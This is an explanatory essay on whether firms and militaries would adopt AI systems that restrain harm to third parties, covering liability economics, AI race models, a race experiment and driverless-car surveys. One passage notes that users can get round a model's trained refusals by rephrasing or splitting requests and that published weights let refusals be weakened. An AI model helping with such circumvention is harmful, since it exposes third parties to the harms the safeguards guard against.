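# Would markets and militaries adopt AI systems designed to restrain harm to people?

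## What it means for an AI system to restrain harm, and who pays for it

An AI system shows restraint when its design or terms of use stop or limit actions that would harm people, even if the user wants those actions. Examples include a chatbot that will not draft a fraudulent invoice and a drone that cannot fire until an officer approves the target. Restraint usually has a downside for its owner, such as a lost sale or a slower machine, while much of the benefit goes to people who had no part in the purchase. Companies and armed forces have to decide whether to build or buy restrained systems when their rivals may do without them. Economists have long studied similar decisions, mostly about pollution and road accidents.

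Suppose a chain of shops buys a facial-recognition system to catch shoplifters. The chain is the buyer, and the guard who watches the screen is the user. A woman who comes in to get out of the rain is a *third party*, someone the system affects but who did not make, buy or use it. The chain wants fewer thefts for its money. The guard wants a system that does not send him to seize the wrong person. The woman, whom nobody consulted, would rather nobody kept a record of which branches she visits and when.

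### Three properties that share the name "safety"

People in the industry use "safety" for at least three properties of an AI system. Reliability means that the system does what its buyer wants. Protection of the user means that it does not hurt the person operating it or relying on its answers. Restraint towards third parties means that it limits the harm it does to everyone else, even when it works perfectly and the buyer is satisfied.

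Writers on the subject mix these properties. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) calls a system safe if it reliably works as intended, which is the first property. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) groups together toxic output, unqualified advice and help with misconduct, although bad advice mainly hurts the deploying firm's customers and help with misconduct mainly hurts outsiders.

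The properties can conflict. A more accurate face-matcher will spare the woman a false arrest, which the chain wants too, but it will also make her easier to track if a manager decides to do so.

Buyers have a direct reason to pay for the first two. Customers who know a product's risks will pay less for a risky one, as Shavell (2008) explains in *liability for accidents*, so its maker has reason to improve it even if no court gets involved. Miceli and Segerson (2013), in *Products Liability When Consumers Vary in Their Susceptibility to Harm*, identify this willingness to pay as the main difference between product accidents and accidents between strangers. The woman in the shop doesn't pay for the cameras, so she has no payment to withhold. The same difference appears in insurance. People who may be hurt themselves stay somewhat careful even when a policy covers their losses, because money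 does not undo an injury. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) notes that this makes carelessness a smaller problem in first-party insurance than in cover for harm to others.

All of this assumes that buyers can see the risk, and often they can't. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) describes the case of the Ford Pinto, a car whose fuel tank could explode in a rear-end collision. According to the 1977 account it relies on, Ford estimated that lawsuits would cost less than a recall and kept building the car. Many of the people at risk were Ford's own customers, but car buyers don't inspect fuel tanks, and neural networks are even harder to inspect.

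The problem remains for third parties even when everyone is well informed. Economists call a harm or benefit that falls on people with no part in the decision an *externality*. Askell and colleagues illustrate it with a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagens over a brake fault that endangered pedestrians and other drivers as well as the people inside. That case is fairly easy, because a good brake protects everybody and the driver wants one anyway. The problem is worse with image generators. When someone uses one to make intimate pictures of a person who never consented, the product's price doesn't reflect the harm to the victim. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the field, describes this as a typical market failure.

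### Where restraint can sit, and who can remove it

A developer can train a model to restrain harm. *Claude's Constitution* describes the behaviour Anthropic aims for in its Claude models. It separates the model's *principals*, the people and firms on whose behalf it acts, from third parties whose interests should still count. It compares the model to a contractor who builds what the client wants but follows the safety codes that protect others. A business that builds a product on Claude may change many default behaviours, though only within Anthropic's policies. Anthropic has more freedom, because the document covers its general-access models and the company states that some models for specialised uses do not fully fit it. Users cannot remove the training, but they sometimes get round it by rephrasing a request or breaking it into harmless-looking steps. If a developer publishes a model's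 weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone with a copy can modify the model and weaken its refusals.

A technical lock or filter sits outside the model. It may screen requests and answers, cap a vehicle's speed, or block a weapon inside a marked zone. A supplier that hosts the system on its own servers can prevent the buyer from disabling the filter, but a buyer that runs the system on its own machines can usually switch it off. Filters also need extra computing power, which gives the buyer a small but constant incentive to do so.

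Restraint can also be only a written rule. A *usage policy* states what customers may use a supplier's system for, but it doesn't itself block prohibited uses. To enforce it, the supplier has to find out about a breach and be willing to cut off a paying customer. The supplier can also waive a term, and a large enough buyer can make removing it a condition of the sale, as the Pentagon tried to do with Anthropic.

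Finally, an organisation can require a human decision before the system acts. In the shop, the guard must look at both photographs before he stops anyone. Unless a law imposes this safeguard, the buyer controls it, and can keep the rule but make it ineffective. For example, a guard who is sent three hundred matches an hour will approve them all. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a purchasing agent, a program that buys things for its owner, that places forty orders before anyone looks.

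The motives of whoever can remove a safeguard therefore matter at least as much as the engineering. A buyer who can remove it will keep it for about as long as there is a reason to. Even if only the supplier can remove it, the supplier still has to sell to that buyer, and so has an incentive to remove it if the buyer objects.

### When a buyer adopts restraint

A buyer that looks only to its own interests adopts restraint if

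B + L ≥ C + R

Here B is the buyer's own benefit from restraint, such as customers who trust it more. L is the liability and penalties it expects to avoid. C is the *capability cost*, meaning the performance, speed or revenue lost by making the system restrained. R is the advantage that rivals gain over the buyer by using unrestrained systems. Without such rivals, R would be zero, but the buyer would still bear C.

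The condition above has no separate term for harm to strangers. Such harm counts only through B, if customers, staff or owners care about it, and through L, if a court or regulator makes the buyer pay. Anthropic makes a similar distinction in the costs it says Claude should weigh, listing "harms to the world" first and then, separately, reputational, legal, political and financial harms to the company. A maker that considered only the harms to itself would be applying the same condition.

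Researchers have measured part of C, which they call the *alignment tax*. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines it as the drop in a model's score on general tests after safety training. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) cites studies that found such a drop. In one, training on human feedback lowered performance in translation, reading comprehension and question answering. In another, a reasoning model's general ability fell further as its trainers made it safer. The survey defines the tax as an inevitable loss, which seems too strong. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that mixing synthetic texts into a model's early training data had only a marginal effect on general capabilities. It also predicts that developers will use a safety technique more readily when the tax is low, and it counts the trouble of implementing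 the technique as part of the tax.

The commercial part of C doesn't show up in test scores. Askell and colleagues mention a speed limit on self-driving cars and the revenue a company gives up when it declines to build a certain kind of facial-recognition system.

Suppose a firm runs an AI system that does $10 million of harm a year to strangers. A restrained design would prevent all of it and cost the firm $1 million a year. Let B and R be zero for now. The courts are slow and the harm is hard to prove, so the firm expects to pay for only 5% of it, which makes L $0.5 million. Adopting the design would cost the firm $1 million to save $0.5 million, so it declines. Society avoids the $1 million expense but suffers $10 million of preventable harm, a net loss of $9 million a year.

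The firm switches to restraint once it has to bear 10% of the $10 million harm, because that share equals the $1 million cost. In general, it adopts restraint when its share of the total harm, H, is at least (C + R − B) / H.

Small changes in the other terms move that threshold considerably. If customers will pay $0.5 million more for the restrained version, the original 5% is just enough. If unrestrained rivals would take $2 million of the firm's profit, the threshold rises to 30%. Restraint would then also achieve less, because some of the harm would move with the customers to the rivals' systems.

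A firm's share of the harm may be low for ordinary reasons. Shavell shows that if courts hold injurers liable only with probability q, damages must be 1/q times the harm for the expected payment to equal the harm. If the 5% in the example is this probability, full correction requires damages of twenty times the harm, although twice the harm would be enough to get the design adopted. A firm also cannot pay more than it owns, so the largest harms are the least well covered. And no rule can work until someone traces the damage to an actor, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* points out for agents whose orders affect vendors, competitors and workers. With AI systems, this means tracing it through a developer, an application builder, a deploying firm and a user, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* leaves open whether current liability law can do so.

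Who pays also depends on the liability rule. Under strict liability, an injurer pays for all the harm it causes, while under a negligence rule it pays only if it took less care than the court requires. A firm that meets the court's standard therefore pays nothing for the remaining harm and has no reason to run the system less often. Shavell worked this out in a 1980 article, *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, which treats accidents between sellers and strangers as a separate case. For example, a shop chain could meet every standard of care for its cameras and still put up far too many.

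### The same terms for an armed force

| Term | For a company | For an armed force |
|---|---|---|
| B | Trust, a higher price, staff who stay | Fewer losses to its own fire, ammunition saved, weapons that commanders can predict |
| L | Damages, fines, insurance premiums | Prosecution under the law of war, loss of allies, loss of legitimacy |
| C | Weaker or slower products, sales refused | Slower attacks, missed targets |
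| R | Lost market share | Lost ground, lost soldiers, perhaps a lost battle |

The relevant law, *international humanitarian law*, requires attackers to distinguish combatants from civilians and forbids excessive civilian harm. Few civilians can sue an army that attacks them. Penalties come from allies, tribunals and public opinion, often years later, and a victorious state may escape them. The losses from restraint (R) can come the same afternoon. These losses and penalties also can't be compared in a single unit, as a firm's can in dollars, so a commander has to use judgement to weigh losing a platoon against losing an ally's goodwill.

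This doesn't settle the matter against restraint. A weapon that hits a bus has also missed its military target, and L may be very large for an army that depends on foreign ammunition. R also depends partly on what countries believe about each other, and those beliefs may be wrong. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, countries may hold back from safety measures, particularly if they perceive that others are not adopting comparable ones.

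### Two opposed hypotheses

On one view, competition removes restraint. R is large and grows as rivals cut corners, while L stays small because the victims are scattered and the harm is hard to trace. Each company then reduces its safety effort because others do or might, which is a *race to the bottom*. A firm that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) already treats competitive underinvestment in safety as a familiar mechanism. The argument holds only if being early is an advantage, as Askell and colleagues concede. Latecomers can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and R shrinks where that is worth more than a head start.

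The opposing view is that trust and liability make restraint profitable. Drug companies compete hard to reach the market first but seldom race to the bottom on safety. Grey and Segerie, following Askell and colleagues, attribute this to strict approval rules, heavy liability and patients' preference for proven medicines. This is encouraging, though much of the incentive comes from liability that legislatures and courts had to create.

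In Tsoy's mathematical version, one supplier provides a language model to several competing firms, and each firm bears the cost of its own accidents, in reputation or penalties. A firm that lowers this cost can undercut its rivals and take some of their sales. The firms therefore generally invest more in safety than they would if they jointly maximised the industry's profit. When two firms sell moderately similar goods (0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1), a given saving is worth a third more to the firm that achieves it than to the industry as a whole, by Tsoy's formulas. The supplier may invest too little in safety training, because the training helps every customer but the supplier recovers only part of the gain through fees.

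The result supports the second view, but within limits. Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks and assumes that extra safety data never makes the model less useful, which removes much of C. More competitors can also lower each firm's investment by reducing its profits. The most important limit is that firms respond only to accidents that cost them something. If that cost is zero, as it nearly is when a stranger cannot find out whose system harmed her, the same formula gives no safety investment by the firms, though higher fines raise investment again.

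The two hypotheses could each be right about different markets. If the first is right, restraint should disappear soonest where competition is close and victims cannot win compensation. If the second is right, restraint should survive where buyers can see it and courts can trace harm to its source.

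## What race models and a race experiment predict

A race model is a set of equations about competitors who gain by finishing first and can finish sooner by taking less care. Researchers use it to find out which assumptions are enough to make competition destroy restraint and which ones protect it, but it doesn't forecast what any company will do.

A race to the bottom can start when two rival companies each plan six weeks of testing. If one cuts its testing to five weeks, it may win the market, and the other may lose it by staying at six. So both drop to five, then to four, and continue until cutting another week would cost more in accidents than it would bring in sales. Economists call this outcome a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices from which nobody can do better by changing only their own. Both companies would rather have stayed at six weeks, since neither has gained a lead and both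 now sell a riskier product.

### A race with one finish line

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a capability c between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. It then chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losing teams' precautions don't affect these probabilities.

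The larger μ is, the more skill counts. If μ is 10, a team that abandons every precaution gains one point, while skill can be worth ten. If μ is 0.1, skill can be worth only 0.1 points, so the result depends almost entirely on how much precaution each team abandons.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works and 0 if anybody's AI causes a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − e, where e is *enmity*, or how much the team minds a rival's safe win. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

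In the first case, no team knows any team's capability, even its own. Armstrong and his co-authors thought this was close to the state of AI research in 2013, when groups knew their budgets but not how hard the problem was. All teams are in the same position, so in a symmetric equilibrium they choose the same safety level s and each wins with probability 1/n. Suppose one team then lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε.

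1. Its score rises by ε. Wherever the best rival's capability lies, the chance that the team's own capability falls in the slice of width ε just below it is ε/μ. The team's chance of winning therefore rises by ε/μ.
2. Winning is worth s to the team, and a rival's win is worth s(1 − e). The difference is se, so the extra chance of winning is worth εse/μ.
3. In the 1/n of cases that the team would have won anyway, the risk of disaster is now higher by ε. That costs it ε/n.

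At equilibrium the gain equals the cost, so se/μ = 1/n, which gives

s = μ/(ne)

up to the maximum of 1. With μ = 1 and full enmity, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and five teams choose 0.2. With enmity of 0.2 the formula gives 2.5 for two teams, which means complete safety, and exactly 1 for five. A sixth team would bring safety down to 0.83.

In a second version each team knows its own capability but nobody else's. The equilibrium safety level is then

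s = c/(1 + (n − 1)e)

again up to 1. A team with a capability of 0.6 and full enmity chooses 0.3 against one rival and 0.12 against four. Weak teams take the most risk. They win only when every rival is weaker still, so they seldom have a victory to spoil.

In a third version everyone knows everything, and the leader's safety level s depends on its margin Δ over the runner-up. To overtake, the runner-up would have to lower its own safety level to s − Δ. Overtaking would then be worth s − Δ to it, while letting the leader win would be worth s(1 − e). The two are equal when s = Δ/e, so that is the highest safety level the leader can choose without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake. The leader is therefore less careful when the runner-up is closer behind.

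The paper's formulas give these chances of disaster when μ = 1:

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0% | 44% | 19% |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0% | 54% | 39% |

Ignorance is always the safest condition in this model, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues. Knowledge increases the danger because a team that has it can tell when skimping on safety will be to its advantage. Whether private or public knowledge is worse depends on μ and e.

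Lower enmity reduces the danger in every version. More teams usually increase it, but they reduce it when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot, because the winner of a larger race is less likely to be weak and reckless. In that case, with e = 0.5 and μ = 6, the risk falls from 2.1% with two teams to 0.5% with five.

### When a rule would help the racers

Whether such a race needs a regulator depends on how large the risk is. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models two types of developer. Safe developers move at speed 1. Unsafe developers move at a higher speed, k, but each loses everything with probability p. Here the prize for finishing is assumed to be far larger than anything the developers earn on the way.

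If everyone is Unsafe, the racers reach the prize k times as fast and keep it with probability 1 − p. They are all better off being Safe if k(1 − p) is below 1, which means

p > 1 − 1/k

What they actually do is a separate question. In the model, developers copy whichever approach earns more. A Safe developer gets half the prize against another Safe one and nothing against an Unsafe one. An Unsafe developer gets the whole prize against a Safe one and half against its own kind, multiplied each time by k(1 − p). Against an even mix of opponents, Safe earns more only if 1/2 is greater than (3/2)k(1 − p), or

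p > 1 − 1/(3k)

If cutting corners makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, the two thresholds are 33% and 78%. Above 78%, developers are careful without any rule. Below 33%, they cut corners and are better off doing so, so a rule would only delay the prize. Han and colleagues call the range between the two thresholds the dilemma zone. In this range, developers would all prefer safety but end up without it, and a regulator can make them better off.

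In a very long race, the prize matters less than the income earned along the way, so safe behaviour spreads more easily. Under some conditions, the racers would even gain from taking more risk than they do. These judgements about welfare cover only the racers. Han and colleagues also let a setback spread from the developer that caused it to its competitors, which did not change the thresholds, but they still left out people outside the race.

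### The experiment

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, put paid volunteers into a race of this kind. Each round, two players acting as companies chose Safe or Unsafe. Safe moved a player forward 1 step and Unsafe 1.5. If both chose Safe, each earned 1 unit for the round, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. After five rounds, each further round had a 20% chance of being the last, which makes an average of nine rounds. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

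Unsafe moves carried a private risk. A player who won or tied could suffer a setback that wiped out everything earned in the race. The chance of this was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, for a player who had chosen Unsafe in every round, and half that for a player who had chosen it half the time.

These numbers create a dilemma. Over nine rounds, two players who always choose Safe end with 59 units each. Two who always choose Unsafe can expect 61 each if the maximum risk is 10%, 27 if it is 60%, and 7 if it is 90%.

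The researchers' preregistered hypotheses failed. They expected more Safe play at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, but from the second round on, players chose Unsafe 56.4% of the time at 90% and 55.8% at 60%. They also expected a player's taste for gambles, measured in a separate task, to predict Unsafe choices, but it did not.

This result also fits the theory poorly. By Han and colleagues' thresholds, a maximum risk of 60% falls in the dilemma zone and 90% in the zone where developers should behave carefully of their own accord, so behaviour should have changed most between those two levels. One reason it didn't may be that the maximum risk overstates the danger of playing Unsafe only occasionally. Against an opponent who always plays Safe, a single Unsafe move in nine rounds wins the whole prize and carries only a 10% chance of a setback, even in the 90% group.

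Players in the 10% group did choose Unsafe more often, 64.0% of the time. But the researchers added this group after seeing the earlier results, and its members differed from the others. South Africans made up 69% of it, compared with 23% of the 60% group. Once the analysis adjusted for nationality, age, sex and willingness to take risks, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

The researchers then looked for patterns they hadn't predicted, using 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The clearest was imitation, with players more likely to choose Unsafe when their opponent had just done so. The odds of an Unsafe choice were then about 2.4 times as high (log-odds coefficient 0.863). In the fullest regression, they were 1.8 times as high for a player who had just chosen Safe (coefficient 0.607, p = 0.002).

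The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players chose Safe, each step behind raised a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third (each step of lead changed the log-odds by −0.296, p = 0.048). Without a control for the player's first move, the coefficient is −0.238 and no longer significant (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the effect reversed, and those who were ahead were somewhat more likely to choose Unsafe again.

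Even the evidence for imitation is weaker than it looks. In the preregistered type of regression, the coefficient on the opponent's last move narrowly misses the usual threshold for significance (0.282, p = 0.057). The two players in a pair also share a history, so one player's move may not have caused the other's, and Fernández Domingos and Han warn against reading the coefficients as causal. The results are consistent with each side cutting corners because the other does, but a new experiment that preregistered this prediction would test it much better.

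### Rivals that can slow down

A real developer can watch its rivals and change speed over time, and several papers from 2026 take this into account.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose their speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). Safety research advances at a constant speed g, below 1. There is no danger while the leading firm's AI stays within what safety research can handle. Beyond that point, a disaster may strike at any time and permanently end both firms' profits. Each firm's profit grows at rate α with its own progress and shrinks at rate β with its rival's.

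The two firms *pace* when they advance together only as fast as safety research does. Whether they will do so depends on the effective hazard, a single risk rate that summarises how dangerous an all-out race would be. If both firms slow from full speed to g, each gives up a net (1 − g)(α − β) in profit growth, because the rival's slower progress offsets part of the loss. If the effective hazard is below this net loss, pacing isn't worth it even when both firms do it, and only racing is stable.

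A firm that slows while its rival always races gives up more, namely (1 − g)α. If the hazard exceeds this larger figure, permanent racing is not stable, because a firm gains by slowing for a time even if its rival does not. If the hazard is between the two figures, racing and pacing are both stable, and which one occurs depends on what each firm expects of the other.

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Fudenberg and Koh work through a case with a hazard of 0.9, in which both firms would prefer to pace. But a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing ends up with about 1.5% less than if it had raced from the start, and this small loss is enough to keep the race going.

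Secrecy makes agreement harder. Suppose a firm sees its rival's progress only when the rival releases a product, some months after building it. A firm that breaks the pace can then gain a lead before anyone reacts. If the hazard is between the lower and upper cutoffs, pacing survives only if the delay is short enough. Above the upper cutoff, pacing can survive any delay, and below the lower cutoff, it fails however short the delay is.

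This seems to contradict the finding that ignorance is safest. But the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model choose once and can't respond to anything, so they can use knowledge only to spot an opportunity to get ahead. Firms that can respond can also use it to punish a cheat, and the prospect of punishment holds the agreement together. Since AI companies release one model after another, Fudenberg and Koh's account of information is probably the better guide.

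Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that race towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with abilities as broad as a person's, and divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same industry-wide pool of resources is split among more firms, more of it goes to speed and less to safety. Firms expect to gain from reaching AGI if the market is below a critical size. Above that size, they expect AGI to leave them worse off but race anyway, because staying out would not protect them from a disaster that a rival causes. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues conclude that mergers, limits on resources or a cautious public competitor could help in some circumstances.

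*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* separates three pressures on AI labs to move quickly. Labs prefer profits now to profits later (discounting). Each lab counts only its own share of the risk its speed adds, which is a third if there are three labs (shared hazard). The lab that arrives first takes a larger part of the market (the contest). In the paper's main scenario, three racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that can do machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule, they would take 69 months, with a 4.1% chance.

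Removing the contest first closes more than 90% of that gap. Its share is smaller if it is removed last, because shared hazard multiplies the effect of the contest. The average over both orders is 65%, or 44% if racing carries a 25% risk instead.

The contest's importance is partly an assumption. The 18 months and the 75% are judgements from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The paper also assumes that racing labs put half their computing power into research, and it sets the strength of the contest at whatever level produces that choice. For labs to choose this, the three pressures together have to outweigh a safety benefit of 8.3% for each month of delay. Discounting and shared hazard account for only 0.75 percentage points, so the contest has to account for the rest. If the estimate of how hard labs race were lower, the contest would matter less.

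The model is more useful for predicting what one careful lab can achieve. If one lab alone adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down only part of the way, and the industry gets much less than the full reduction in risk. A safety agreement that sets no limit on speed, such as the White House accord of September 2026, does not slow the race in this model. If every lab published its findings immediately, nobody could get ahead and the labs would slow to the coordinated pace without any rule, but in practice labs publish late and leave things out.

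### The case for expecting care

Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, accept that competition can push AI companies to invest too little in safety, but they object to treating this as inevitable. Customers, courts and regulators already give companies in most industries reasons to make safe products, and those reasons matter more to a company that expects to deal with the same customers and officials for many years.

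Armstrong and colleagues' race ends when somebody wins, so it leaves out such long relationships. Askell and colleagues suggest that AI development may have no finish line. Companies would then compete indefinitely to stay ahead, and a company's reputation for carelessness would carry over to its next product. An endless race still rewards speed, especially when the leaders are close together. But a company with a large lead has less reason to sacrifice safety to extend it, which agrees with the model where everyone knows everything, in which such a leader is careful.

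They also point out that many of the people who run companies care whether their products hurt people. Their analysis assumes the worst case, in which companies seek only profit. They warn that this assumption can come true if everyone makes it.

Even so, Askell and colleagues think the usual incentives are weaker for AI than for other products, partly because buyers can't see the risks. They therefore treat responsible development as a problem of cooperation, which they say is easier under five conditions: companies trust each other, they gain a lot if all are careful, they lose a lot if none are, a company that is careful alone loses little, and a company that cheats gains little.

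The later models give rough values for some of these. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, being careful alone costs about 1.5%, which a modest subsidy or a loyal customer could cover. Disclosing new capabilities quickly reduces the gain from cheating and gives rivals reason to trust each other. A large shared loss matters most in that model, because a race cannot last if it is dangerous enough to the racers themselves.

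### When only strangers are hurt

All of these racers risk losses themselves. A disaster leaves every team in Armstrong and colleagues' model with nothing, and it ends both firms' profits in Fudenberg and Koh's. The players in the experiment risked their own winnings. By contrast, a company that builds a shop camera suffers no comparable loss when the camera gets an innocent visitor arrested or tracks her from branch to branch.

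Armstrong and colleagues do not treat this case, but their derivation is easy to adapt. If an accident hurts only outsiders, the winner keeps its prize of 1 whatever happens and each loser gets 1 − e. The third step of the derivation then disappears, because extra risk no longer lowers the team's payoff. Lower safety still raises its chance of winning, so any team with some enmity chooses s = 0, however many rivals it has and however much skill counts. Five teams with enmity of 0.2, which were completely safe in the original model when nobody knew any capability, take no precautions in this version.

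The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model count only their own lost profits, so a danger that threatens only strangers gives them an effective hazard of zero, and they never pace themselves. In Han and colleagues' model, the same danger sets the risk p to zero, and their reasoning would then imply that regulation is inadvisable at any speed. That conclusion holds only if the harm to strangers is ignored. If Unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast, racing adds half a prize for every prize that careful developers would have won in the same time, so society is worse off once the expected harm to strangers exceeds the value of that half prize.

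If the experiment had no private risk, two players who always chose Unsafe would earn 68 units each, compared with 59 each for two who always chose Safe. They would face no dilemma, since both would do better if both chose Unsafe. Strictly speaking, this isn't a race to the bottom, because the players get the outcome they want. A company with no rivals would drop the same precautions if they reduced its profits at all.

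This limits what cooperation between companies can do. The five conditions help companies reach a result they all prefer. If none of them bears the harm, trust and openness between them do not protect the stranger, and they might even use a pact to keep safeguards off the market.

Companies can still suffer when their products harm strangers. A scandal over one firm's product may bring strict rules for the whole industry, so each firm has a stake in the others' behaviour. Some people may also take more care with a stranger's safety than with their own £2. The experiment couldn't test this because its players could hurt only themselves, which Fernández Domingos and Han list as a limitation.

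Expert opinion suggests a wide gap between those who make decisions about AI and those who suffer harm from it. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 specialists to rate 24 risks over the next five years. Competition that leads developers or states to release unsafe systems ranked among the five most severe, and the specialists put its chance of causing catastrophic harm at 16.6% if present practices continue. They judged users and the public the most vulnerable to AI risks in general, and developers and governments the most responsible for dealing with them. Nobody can yet check these judgements against events.

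Liability can put the missing cost back into the race. Suppose that a winner whose AI harms outsiders forfeits a share q of its prize. Winning is then worth 1 − q(1 − s) and losing is still worth 1 − e. When no team knows any capability, the same steps as before give

s = 1 + μ/n − e/q

within the limits of 0 and 1. With μ = 1, two teams with enmity of 0.2 become completely safe once an accident costs the winner 40% of its prize. Five such teams take no care until the share passes a sixth, and they are completely safe only if the winner stands to lose everything. With five teams at full enmity, nobody takes any precautions until the winner would forfeit more than five-sixths of the prize, and even the loss of all of it brings safety up to only 0.2.

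## Driverless cars that protect strangers as well as passengers

The maker of a driverless car decides in advance how much risk to put on pedestrians and how much on passengers, and only the passengers are customers. In the race models, a firm whose accidents hurt only outsiders took no care unless a court or regulator penalized it. Driverless cars offer a check on that prediction, because researchers have asked people which car they would buy, and robotaxis (company-owned self-driving taxis) have driven hundreds of millions of miles.

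### The car people admire and the car they would buy

Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015), in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, asked Americans about a driverless car that is about to hit several pedestrians and can spare them only by swerving, which will kill its own passenger. An impartial car (the paper's word is "utilitarian") does whatever kills the fewest people, while a protective car saves its passenger however many others die.

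*Science* published the work in 2016. It consists of six online surveys run from June to November 2015, with 1,928 participants in all. The researchers recruited them on Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, and paid them 25 cents each.

| Survey | Participants | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 182 | Is it more moral to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians? | 76% said yes |
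| 2 | 451 | The same, with 1 to 100 pedestrians to save | 23% approved of the sacrifice to save one; approval rose with the number |
| 3 | 259 | How likely are you to buy each car, if a relative rides with you? | Protective 50, impartial 19 |
| 4 | 267 | How many of 100 points do you give a car that kills its passenger to save ten people? | 50 for morality, 50 as a car for others, 33 as a car to buy |
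| 5 | 376 | Should the law enforce such sacrifices? | Average agreement below 50 out of 100 in every version |
| 6 | 393 | How likely are you to buy a driverless car with and without such a law? | 59 without, 21 with |

The figures for surveys 3, 4 and 6 are median answers on a scale of about 100 points, so the 21 in the last row doesn't mean that 21% of people would buy the car.

Participants had few moral doubts about cars that would sacrifice their passengers to save more people, but they did not want to own one. In the first survey, they rated how cars ought to be programmed on a scale from 0 (protect the passenger at all costs) to 100 (minimise deaths), and the median answer was 85. Even those who imagined a relative in the car with them rated the sacrifice above the midpoint for morality.

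Bonnefon and his co-authors draw an argument from this:

1. Most people would like other people's cars to be impartial, because fewer people would then die on the road.
2. Whatever the others own, each buyer is safer in a protective car. The pedestrians it would kill have no say in the purchase, so their deaths are an externality. If both cars are on sale, few people will buy the impartial one.
3. A law could require every driverless car to be impartial. But some buyers would then go on driving themselves, and human drivers crash more. The deaths from slower adoption could outnumber the lives the law saves.

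An invented example shows how strong the third step can be. Suppose human drivers kill 1,000 people a year in some country and driverless cars would prevent 900 of those deaths. (The paper cites an estimate that they could eliminate up to 90% of accidents.) Suppose the impartial rule would save 5 more people a year. If the rule delays the changeover by a year, 900 more people die, and the rule would take 180 years to save that many. Even a week's delay leads to about 17 more deaths, which is more than the rule prevents in three years.

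The evidence for such a delay is the drop from 59 to 21 in the sixth survey. That question changed both the car's programming and the government's role, so some participants may have been objecting to the government. But the third survey found a similar drop, from 50 to 19, without mentioning any law, so the car itself probably put people off.

### Objections to the surveys

Bonnefon and colleagues accept that such crashes may be exceedingly rare. Rarity weakens the case for a mandate, which would save fewer lives, but it should also make the mandate easier to accept, since a buyer gives up almost no safety by riding in an impartial car. Acceptance then depends on whether buyers respond to the real odds or to the thought of a car killing their child. The researchers expect these cases to weigh disproportionately in people's decisions because of their emotional force.

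A more serious weakness is that nobody in the surveys bought anything. In 2015 the participants had no such car to try and no price to consider, and the scenarios specified exactly who would die, which no real car can predict with certainty. The researchers describe the results as public feeling that may not last, recorded at the very start of a new issue.

The surveys may also have made people look more selfish than they are by asking them to imagine family members in the car. *Human Biases Preventing The Widespread Adoption Of Self-Driving Cars* (2021) notes that participants who imagined riding alone slightly preferred the impartial car, and that the average car carries fewer than 1.5 people. However, this is a reinterpretation of the same surveys, not a new test. *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism* (2017) reports a virtual driving study in which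 people's choices mostly fitted the impartial rule. That supports the finding that people morally approve of the rule, but the study didn't test whether they would buy a car that follows it.

Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving takes part of the decision away from buyers and makers. It requires cars to put human life above property and forbids them to weigh one life against another by personal characteristics such as age. A government ethics commission had proposed more in 2017. It thought that programming a car to reduce the number of injuries could be justified, but that people who create the risks of driving must not sacrifice people who have no part in them. This rule would stop a car from swerving into a bystander to save its passenger, but it doesn't require the car to kill its passenger to save a crowd.

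### What robotaxis have done to pedestrians and cyclists

The surveys assume that the person in the car owns it. A robotaxi passenger buys only a ride, and the operator that owns the fleet chooses the programming. The operator still needs to attract passengers, but it also faces claims when one of its cars hits somebody outside. Robotaxis also often have no passenger to protect. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, examined crash reports that operators file with the US government and found that 52.1% of the driverless cars in them were empty. An empty car can swerve into a wall to avoid hitting someone without endangering a passenger.

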